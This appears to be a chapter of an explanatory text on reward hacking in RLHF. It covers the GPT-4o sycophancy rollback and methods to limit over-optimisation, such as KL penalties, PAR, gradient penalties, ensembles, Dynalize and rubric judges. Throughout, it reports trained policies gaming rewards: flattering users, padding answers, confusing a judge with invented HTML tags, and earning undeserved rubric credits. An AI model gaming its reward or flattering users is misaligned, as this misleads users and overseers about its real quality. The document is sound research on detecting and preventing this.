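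A reward that protects against the right problem can still lose its effect when a developer adds other rewards. This happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

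OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

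OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But a sum of rewards can favour a worse answer even when no single addition would. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal, and two new signals each score it 0.6 higher. With either new signal alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.4. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, though the primary signal hasn't changed. A developer therefore can't establish that a combination is safe by testing its parts separately.

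OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it either. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them. There is a similar reason to be cautious about R1's score on Arena-Hard.

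OpenAI doesn't say whether the primary signal was a rule, a reward model or a mixture, so the episode isn't direct evidence about rule-based rewards. But a weighted sum works the same way in each case, so two learned scores could also outweigh a rule. A gate would avoid this, but OpenAI would have needed one that detects flattery, and no fixed program can do that reliably.

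## Ways of limiting over-optimisation

A rule-based reward protects only the skill it measures, so a developer who trains on essays and conversations still has to deal with the reward model's mistakes. The oldest approach keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Newer methods change the shape of the reward, how it is optimised, the reward model itself, or the list of penalties.

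### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves into unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, at several values of β. The penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, perhaps because a penalised policy avoids changes that don't increase its reward. The gap between the proxy and gold scores therefore widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the settings of the run.

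If the result holds more widely, choosing β and choosing when to stop are nearly the same decision. A developer has to set β before the run, but can choose a stopping point afterwards from saved checkpoints if they have some measure of quality other than the proxy. Stopping early also saves computation, but the policy misses whatever it could still have learned.

A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also lower the gold reward that the policy finally reaches. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained a policy against a single small reward model, a quarter of whose training labels were wrong. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.2, the gold reward no longer fell late in training, but it ended significantly lower than with weaker penalties and better reward models.

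Keeping the policy close to the supervised model doesn't stop it from exploiting errors that the reward model makes on the supervised model's own answers. If the reward model overrates flattery in those answers, the policy can flatter more often without writing anything unfamiliar. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them with almost no KL divergence from the supervised model.

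### Bounding the reward

A developer can also leave the policy free to move but reduce what it gains from very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward, or PAR. It scores one or more reference answers to the same prompt and computes

reward = average over the reference answers of sigmoid(s − s_ref)

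where s is the new answer's score and s_ref a reference answer's. With a single reference answer, this is the same estimated probability of being preferred that Xu and colleagues used in their gate.

The reward can't exceed 1, and it flattens as it approaches that limit. With one reference, raising an answer's score from level with the reference to 1 point above it increases the reward by 0.23, while raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to beat the reference but very little incentive to seek extreme scores. The limit also removes the danger in Kwa and colleagues' construction, because a vastly overrated answer would earn at most 1.

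Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with those of the supervised model. In plain PPO and several of the alternatives, quality began to fall once the average proxy reward passed about 6. With PAR, the proxy reward never got that high. This threshold is specific to their reward model, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. The predicted probability of beating the reference is a more portable measure. It matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, equivalent to a reward gap of 1.4 points, after which the real win rate dropped suddenly.

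The table gives length-controlled win rates against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Minmax rescales scores using the lowest and highest seen so far. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. ODIN trains a separate output to capture the effect of length and discards that output before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Best checkpoint | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
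| Plain PPO | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| ODIN | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| WARM | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Minmax | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on a different test set, so PAR's final score can be higher than its "best" one. At its best, plain PPO was as good as PAR, but a developer who stops training too late loses much less with PAR. When training continued for a second pass, Minmax and WARM declined while PAR held up, though Fu and colleagues expect hacking with any method if training goes on long enough. ODIN's final answers were about four times as long as the supervised model's, which is a warning about narrow fixes.

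The reward model may not be the only cause of plain PPO's fall to 0.1%. PPO's value model predicts very large rewards poorly, which makes the updates erratic. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, which has no value model, they saw no reward hacking even with unbounded scores. With GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than the raw scores, late in training. Part of the problem PAR fixes therefore seems to be a weakness of PPO.

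Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would also undo much of the flattening. Suppose four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their PAR rewards all lie between 0.98 and 1, but their normalised advantages are −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, so the update is about as strong as it would be with the raw scores.

PAR takes little extra compute, since one reference answer per prompt worked as well as ten. But its sigmoid keeps the reward model's ranking of answers. If the reward model scores a flattering answer above a frank one, PAR does too, and best-of-n picks the same answer with or without PAR.

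### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the optimiser instead. The gradient of the average reward measures how fast the reward changes as the policy's weights change. Their method subtracts a penalty for a large gradient:

maximise: average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

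where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards broad, flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward, and away from narrow peaks.

The argument for doing so is that narrow peaks are likely to be errors. If two answers are nearly the same, their true quality should be nearly the same. If the proxy scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's extra loss, compared with a model that knew the true rewards:

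extra loss ≥ 2 × (sigmoid(K) − sigmoid(D))² × P

Here P is the probability that two answers from the policy are close together but differ by more than K in proxy score, and D is the largest possible difference between their true rewards. If K is 3, D is 1 and P is 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.01. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from pure guessing, so the bound is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The proof that flat regions contain fewer such pairs also treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete.

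Their measurements agree with the theory. As they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell together. The run used reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. A gold model rated the resulting summaries above a reference 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary KL penalty, and no fixed value of β did as well as the resets. But resets made no difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

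They then tested the explicit gradient penalty on three kinds of reward. The first row of the table shows how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
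| Rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty was most useful where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it trained against a model judge. Although the judge was given the correct answer, the policies learned to confuse it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty never helped, and it lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points.

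The gradient penalty did best in every row, including those with rule-based rewards. In those rows, the reward was the sum of a correctness score and a format score, and without a penalty the 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on the format. In another run on harder mathematics, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250 without the penalty, and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. The differences are small, but they suggest that the penalty can also help when a reward is correct and the policy optimises only the easy part of it.

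Computing the penalty requires a second gradient, measured after a small step along the first. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step became only about 1% slower.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer a policy into a flat region where the reward is wrong. They didn't observe this, but the most common reward errors in writing may be of this kind. If a reward model slightly overrates every flattering answer, or adds a little for each extra sentence, the error creates no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

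### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy that has found one model's weakness will still get low scores from the others. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores:

mean: the average score

worst case: the lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models all give answer A a score of 3, and give answer B scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2. B has the higher mean, 3.4, but A ranks higher under both cautious methods, because B's lowest score is 2 and its uncertainty-weighted score is −0.5 when λ is 0.5.

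Their ensembles had five members, trained on the same 46,000 pairs and differing only in random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of them to simulate human disagreement. They used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and saw no over-optimisation with either cautious method. Averaging the members' rewards led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Final gold rewards were higher than with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

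In PPO training, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong.

These conditions suit an ensemble unusually well. The labels were flipped at random, so the members learned no common preference from the flips, and the gold model had no human weaknesses for them to learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for summaries and for a helpful assistant, and its results were less encouraging.

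One study pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet when two with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles with varied fine-tuning alone, and both beat single reward models. Few developers could afford to pretrain several large models just to build an ensemble.

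Policies could still hack even the more varied ensembles of reward models. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in each ensemble had all learned these preferences from the same data.

Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half from an error common to all the models and half from an independent error of its own. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging a hundred only reduces it to 0.505. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove the shared error either. If all five models give an answer the same score, 2 points too high, the lowest score is 2 points too high and the penalty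 is zero because the scores are identical.

Some ensembles save memory by sharing most of their weights between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on a single network and reached gold rewards similar to those of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of added weights resisted reward hacking better than members with only their own output layers. In both designs, the members start from the same pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues found limits an ensemble's variety.

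### Collecting fresh labels

Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's current answers deals with unfamiliar answers more directly, though repeated rounds have diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also compared ways of running these rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a gold model that labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round.

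Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting the policy from the supervised model each round worked best. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at those divergences. Training the reward model on only the newest comparisons also helped, but less.

Policies that kept what they had learned in the previous round, instead of restarting, over-optimised again in the second round. In the third and fourth, their average gold reward never rose above zero, although the reward models had improved. By then the policies' answers varied too little for training to improve them. A developer who notices over-optimisation late should therefore go back to an earlier checkpoint before training against a better reward model.

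When real people provide the labels, each round also requires a pause to collect them. New labels correct only the errors that labellers notice, so labels from people as easily misled as the raters in Wen et al. could make the problem worse.

### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for tricks while the policy is learning them. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

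1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It also sees which ones training is making more common.
2. If it finds a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, it writes a description of the habit, and Dynalize adds at most one such penalty to a list.
3. A smaller model judge checks every new answer against the whole list.
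4. Dynalize drops a penalty once the policy's answers no longer trigger it.

The reward is

reward = s − 0.5 × number of penalties the answer triggers

The reward model still defines quality, and the penalties work like a rubric of faults that grows during the training run. They target features that accompany good answers but don't make them good, such as a friendly opening, which becomes repetitive when every answer has one.

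The researchers, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In one, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, which was scored by a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, which were scored by a public reward model based on readers' preferences. The researchers estimated true quality with the benchmarks MindEval, which rates counselling conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

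| Training | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the reward model was the only source of reward, the proxy score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, even though the reward model never scored it. The name of the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts appeared in 1% of the reasoning at first and in 59% later.

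Dynalize at step 200 beat the best checkpoint from ordinary training on both tasks, so it did more than early stopping could. PAR only kept performance from falling after its peak. But Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with the reward model on its own, so it isn't clear whether an ensemble or a gradient penalty would have done as well.

The gains also depend on what counts as quality. Averaged over the last 50 steps of the counselling run, Dynalize led by 0.45 points. About half of this lead came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rewards natural language free of templates and repeated phrases. The lead in clinical accuracy was 0.19. The improvements were mostly in style, though they still matter to a patient reading the replies.

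Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones, in which the chosen answer triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it, mostly in different ways. The two reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on held-out pairs, so that test didn't reveal the problem. This result is weaker evidence against collecting fresh human labels, because no person compared the new pairs and the old reward model helped to choose the winners. Letting the policy hold conversations of up to four replies, so that the reward model could see the repetition, didn't prevent hacking either.

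Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in several answers. In the counselling run, answers opening with "Okay" became more common, as they had without Dynalize, until a penalty covered them. The judge also has to read every answer, about 100,000 in a run of this length. Its verdicts are a learned reward too, and a policy might learn wordings that the judge misses.

Incurring a penalty, unlike failing a gate, can be worthwhile for a policy, because a trick that raises the reward model's score by 1 point still gains 0.5 after one penalty. The model writing the penalties may also mistake good practice for a trick. One penalty in the counselling run covered hedging before an observation, and another covered explaining at length why a technique works, though some patients would want both.

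### Who judged the results

The studies differ in how well they could have detected a remedy that raised the judge's scores without improving quality. The table shows what each study trained on and how it measured quality.

| Remedy and study | Source of the training signal | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, Gao and colleagues | Gold model | The same gold model |
| PAR, Fu and colleagues | Existing preference datasets | DeepSeek-V3 |
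| Reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues | Gold model | The same gold model |
| Gradient penalty on general prompts, Ackermann and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences | GPT-4.1-Nano |
| Gradient penalty on mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues | Rules or a model judge | Correct answers |
| Ensembles, Coste and colleagues | Gold model, with and without random errors | The same gold model |
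| Ensembles for summaries and dialogue, Eisenstein and colleagues | Human preferences | A larger reward model, and PaLM 2 |
| Fresh labels, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | Gold model | The same gold model |
| Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues | Human preferences | GLM 5.2, with two more judges for counselling |

None of the experiments in the table used human raters to judge the results (last column). Where the same model provided the preferences and judged the results, the experiment could show that a remedy kept the policy's answers in line with that model's preferences, but not that people would like the answers better. If GPT-4.1-Nano favoured a certain layout, for example, answers with that layout would score higher both in training and in the evaluation.

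A separate judge is better, but it may share the reward model's preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues added PaLM 2 as a check because they worried that their larger reward model, trained on the same data as the smaller ones, would repeat their errors. In the Dynalize experiments, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the benchmarks, so a policy trained to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalises had an advantage. Two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rated the same counselling conversations and gave Dynalize leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points, at least as large as GLM 5.2's. Nobody made this check for the stories.

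The gradient penalty's results on mathematics problems are the most trustworthy in the table, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a judge's tastes. But mathematics is also the task least like writing.

For writing, the best evidence from human judgments is still Stiennon and colleagues' test of the KL penalty on summaries. A similar test of a newer remedy would be feasible. People would need about 53 hours to make 1,600 comparisons for a run with the remedy and 1,600 for a run without it, at a minute per comparison.

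## Rubrics and model judges in place of preference scores

A preference reward model gives an essay a single score without reasons, so when the score is wrong, a developer can't tell from it what the mistake was. One alternative is to write a rubric for the prompt and have a model judge check the answer against each item. *Rubric Dropout* calls this a standard way to train language models on tasks without verifiable answers. Research teams at Tencent and Alibaba have tried related methods for writing.

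### A rubric for one letter

The table shows an invented rubric for the letter to a landlord, with the verdicts on one attempt at it.

| Criterion | Weight | Can a program check it? | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in German | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 200 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the rent as €940 | 2 | Mostly | Yes |
| Explains what is broken and since when | 3 | No | Yes |
| Asks for the repair by a reasonable date | 3 | No | No |
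| Is firm without being rude | 3 | No | Yes |
| Leaves out anything irrelevant | 1 | No | No |

The usual reward is a weighted share of the criteria:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

This letter gets 11 out of 15, or 0.73. Programs could check at most 5 of the 15 points. Even the rent is only mostly checkable, because a program can find "940" but may fail to detect whether the letter gives it as the rent or as the cost of the repair.

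The rubric score always lies between 0 and 1, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. A developer can also see why the letter lost points, and can change a weight or reword a criterion. But a weighted share lets good points make up for bad ones, so the same letter in English would still get 0.60. A developer who considers German essential could use that check as a gate and leave only the other items in the sum.

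### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 5 for using the right formula and 4 for explaining why doctors only partly correct the acidosis at first. Items like these contain the answer, so judging them is closer to answer matching than to deciding whether a letter is rude.

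In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
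| Judge sees a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points over plain grading. A rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, in whatever form.

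In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one grade from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried asking about each criterion separately and adding up the weights, but this did worse overall, and they suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing a judge a rubric than for replacing one grade with many separate verdicts. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

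The criteria had to suit the prompt. The policy did worse when Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every question, with items such as conciseness.

GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in these experiments and also judged the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned which answers the model rates highly would have done well on both. The results are harder to explain this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy was up to 7% higher in relative terms than after training on the judge's plain grades.

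### Comparing stories instead of grading them

A reference answer is little help in judging a short story, because a good story may have nothing in common with it. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead had a judge compare two texts. The judge first writes principles suited to the task, then criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10.

The Alibaba team built the judge by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known preferences. The model received +1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A new story has no recorded preference to check the judge's score against, so the policy's reward is still learned, although the paper describes it as verifiable.

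Training the policy then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares every answer with the reference.
4. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other answer gets −1.

If more than 80% of the answers get the same verdict, the algorithm discards the prompt, since the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

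Jia and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO using a preference reward model trained on their full set of 200,000 pairs. The reward model predicted preferences better than the judge, with 64.7% accuracy on creative writing compared with 57.5%, but the policy trained with it began to write gibberish. That policy also padded its answers with explanations of how well they met the request. These explanations made up 22% of the answers' average length, compared with under 5% for the policy trained with the judge.

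On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the policy that wrote gibberish scored 8.87 and the other policy scored 8.29. An in-house reward model that the team trained for evaluation ranked them in the opposite order, with scores of 2.83 and 3.84. High WritingBench scores, including those that Qwen3's developers reported, are therefore weak evidence of good writing.

The less accurate judge produced the better policy, which is consistent with experiments by Frick and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues in which held-out accuracy predicted training results poorly. Limiting the reward to +1 or −1 also means the policy can't gain from extreme scores. However, the two runs used different algorithms as well as different scorers, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

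People also compared two policies trained from a supervised fine-tuned model, one with the judge and the other with the reward model. On 166 prompts, they rated the judge-trained policy better 28 times, the other policy better 18 times, and the two about the same 120 times. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The judge's advantage is therefore much less certain when training starts from a model that can already write well.

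### Checking constraints alongside quality

Many writing requests also set firm requirements. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2025) combines a writing reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons with a judge that turns a prompt's requirements into a checklist. An answer passes only if it meets every item. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, checks every item, including those a program could check, such as whether a doctor's reply to a patient opens with an exact sentence. This makes the method easy to apply to new prompts, but a program would make fewer mistakes on those items.

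The method lowers the score of every answer that fails, by just enough to put all of them below the group's average:

penalty = (n × highest failing score + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of answers, k is the number that fail, and γ is the minimum amount by which a failing answer must score below the average. Suppose a user wants an advertising slogan of at most 15 words. One slogan obeys the limit and scores 8.9 for writing, while another breaks it and scores 9.0. If γ is 1, the penalty is 2.1, which lowers the second slogan's score to 6.9. The average is then 7.9, so training makes the first slogan more likely and the second less likely. A fixed penalty might have been too small for some groups of answers and larger than necessary for others.

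The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter policy. WriteEval measures how often a model judge prefers the policy's text to a reference that experts chose from six strong models' answers. IFEval uses programs to check whether the policy's text follows precise instructions.

| Reward used in training | WritingBench | WriteEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Writing score alone | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
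| Checklist alone | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| Writing score with the adaptive penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Training on the writing score alone raised that score higher than in any other run, but answers grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and followed instructions less well. Training on the checklist alone made the writing worse. These two runs are good evidence that neither reward covers what the other measures.

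The evidence for the adaptive penalty itself is weaker, because the method also discards groups in which every answer fails or all the scores are very high or very low. Without this filtering, the method scored 7.34 on WritingBench, so most of its lead over the simple average may come from the filtering.

Human evaluators compared answers to 200 prompts and could call a tie. They preferred the adaptive penalty's answers 45.5% of the time against the policy trained only on the writing score, and 33.5% of the time against the policy trained on the average. Although both figures are below 50%, Liao and colleagues report that their method won more often than it lost in both comparisons.

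A developer can also use rules and rubrics on separate prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

### Introducing criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines pairwise comparisons with a rubric that grows during training. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method needs no stronger model or human labels. For each criterion, such as plot coherence, the judge compares every pair of stories in a group. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other stories it beats.

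Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others has 0.125.

A model can teach itself in this way if it recognises good stories more reliably than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues prove that letting a judge choose between two answers raises expected quality by

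gain = average difference in quality × the judge's edge over chance

The edge is the judge's probability of picking the better answer minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If answers differ by 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 70% of the time on every pair, the edge is 0.2 and the gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The gain disappears if the policy's answers become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. It becomes negative if the policy learns to exploit the judge so well that the judge prefers worse answers.

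They also argue for asking the judge about one criterion at a time. If the judge instead gives a single verdict on ten equally important criteria, that verdict depends mostly on the nine other than the one being measured. In their model, for close comparisons, it gives about a hundredth as much information about any one criterion as a separate question would.

The researchers chose 100 steps based on runs that each trained a policy on a single criterion for 200 steps. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked around step 100 and then declined. The same criterion can therefore be useful at first and harmful soon afterwards.

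The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred a trained 4-billion-parameter policy's stories to those of the untrained model on FictionBench, a fiction benchmark.

| How criteria entered training | Judge graded each story | Judge compared stories |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| One at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories instead of grading them accounted for most of the improvement. Adding criteria gradually improved results by about 4 points with comparisons but did not help with grades. The order of the criteria mattered at least as much as adding them gradually, since three other orders gave results between 73.9% and 81.0%.

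On HealthBench, by contrast, comparisons added little. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, the gradual rubric with grades by 13.4%, and the fixed rubric with grades by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can grade health criteria, such as whether the answer lists a treatment's side effects, without seeing a second answer. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that grading is least reliable for the kind of writing where developers most need a judge.

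Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons between the full method's stories and the untrained model's, and preferred the full method's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training improved the stories. Only model judges measured the full method's advantage over a fixed rubric, so we don't know whether people would notice it. The judges also disagreed about the size of the improvement. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained policy's stories 59.2% of the time, but gave them a slightly lower rubric score than the untrained model's (40.0 compared with 40.8).

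The method compares every pair of stories on every criterion. A group of 8 stories has 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt, and doubling the group size would more than quadruple that number.

### Over-optimisation against a rubric

A policy can gain undeserved points from a rubric when the judge wrongly ticks an item, or when the rubric omits something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

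To measure the judge's errors, they trained the same policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
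|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria it hadn't met. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

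*Rubrics as Rewards* had also used GPT-4o-mini to supply its rewards, which suggests that longer training with the same judge would have been risky. This doesn't invalidate the improvements it reported, because policies can improve a good deal before the peak.

The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, inferred things the answer never stated, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. In the landlord rubric, a judge might tick "Explains what is broken and since when" for a letter that describes the broken heating but gives no date. A developer could split that item in two. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

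Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. With the weaker judge, they stopped converging partway through training. In all four main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use that point to decide when to stop training.

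A better judge doesn't correct flaws in the rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, strong models that marked answers against the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong models that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because most of the criteria give points for including something. An extra claim may then earn a point and usually loses none, so the policy learns to include more claims. This is another form of the familiar preference for length, and it would persist even with a perfectly accurate judge.

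*Rubric Dropout* tries to make a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks hardly changed, and in science the score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout.

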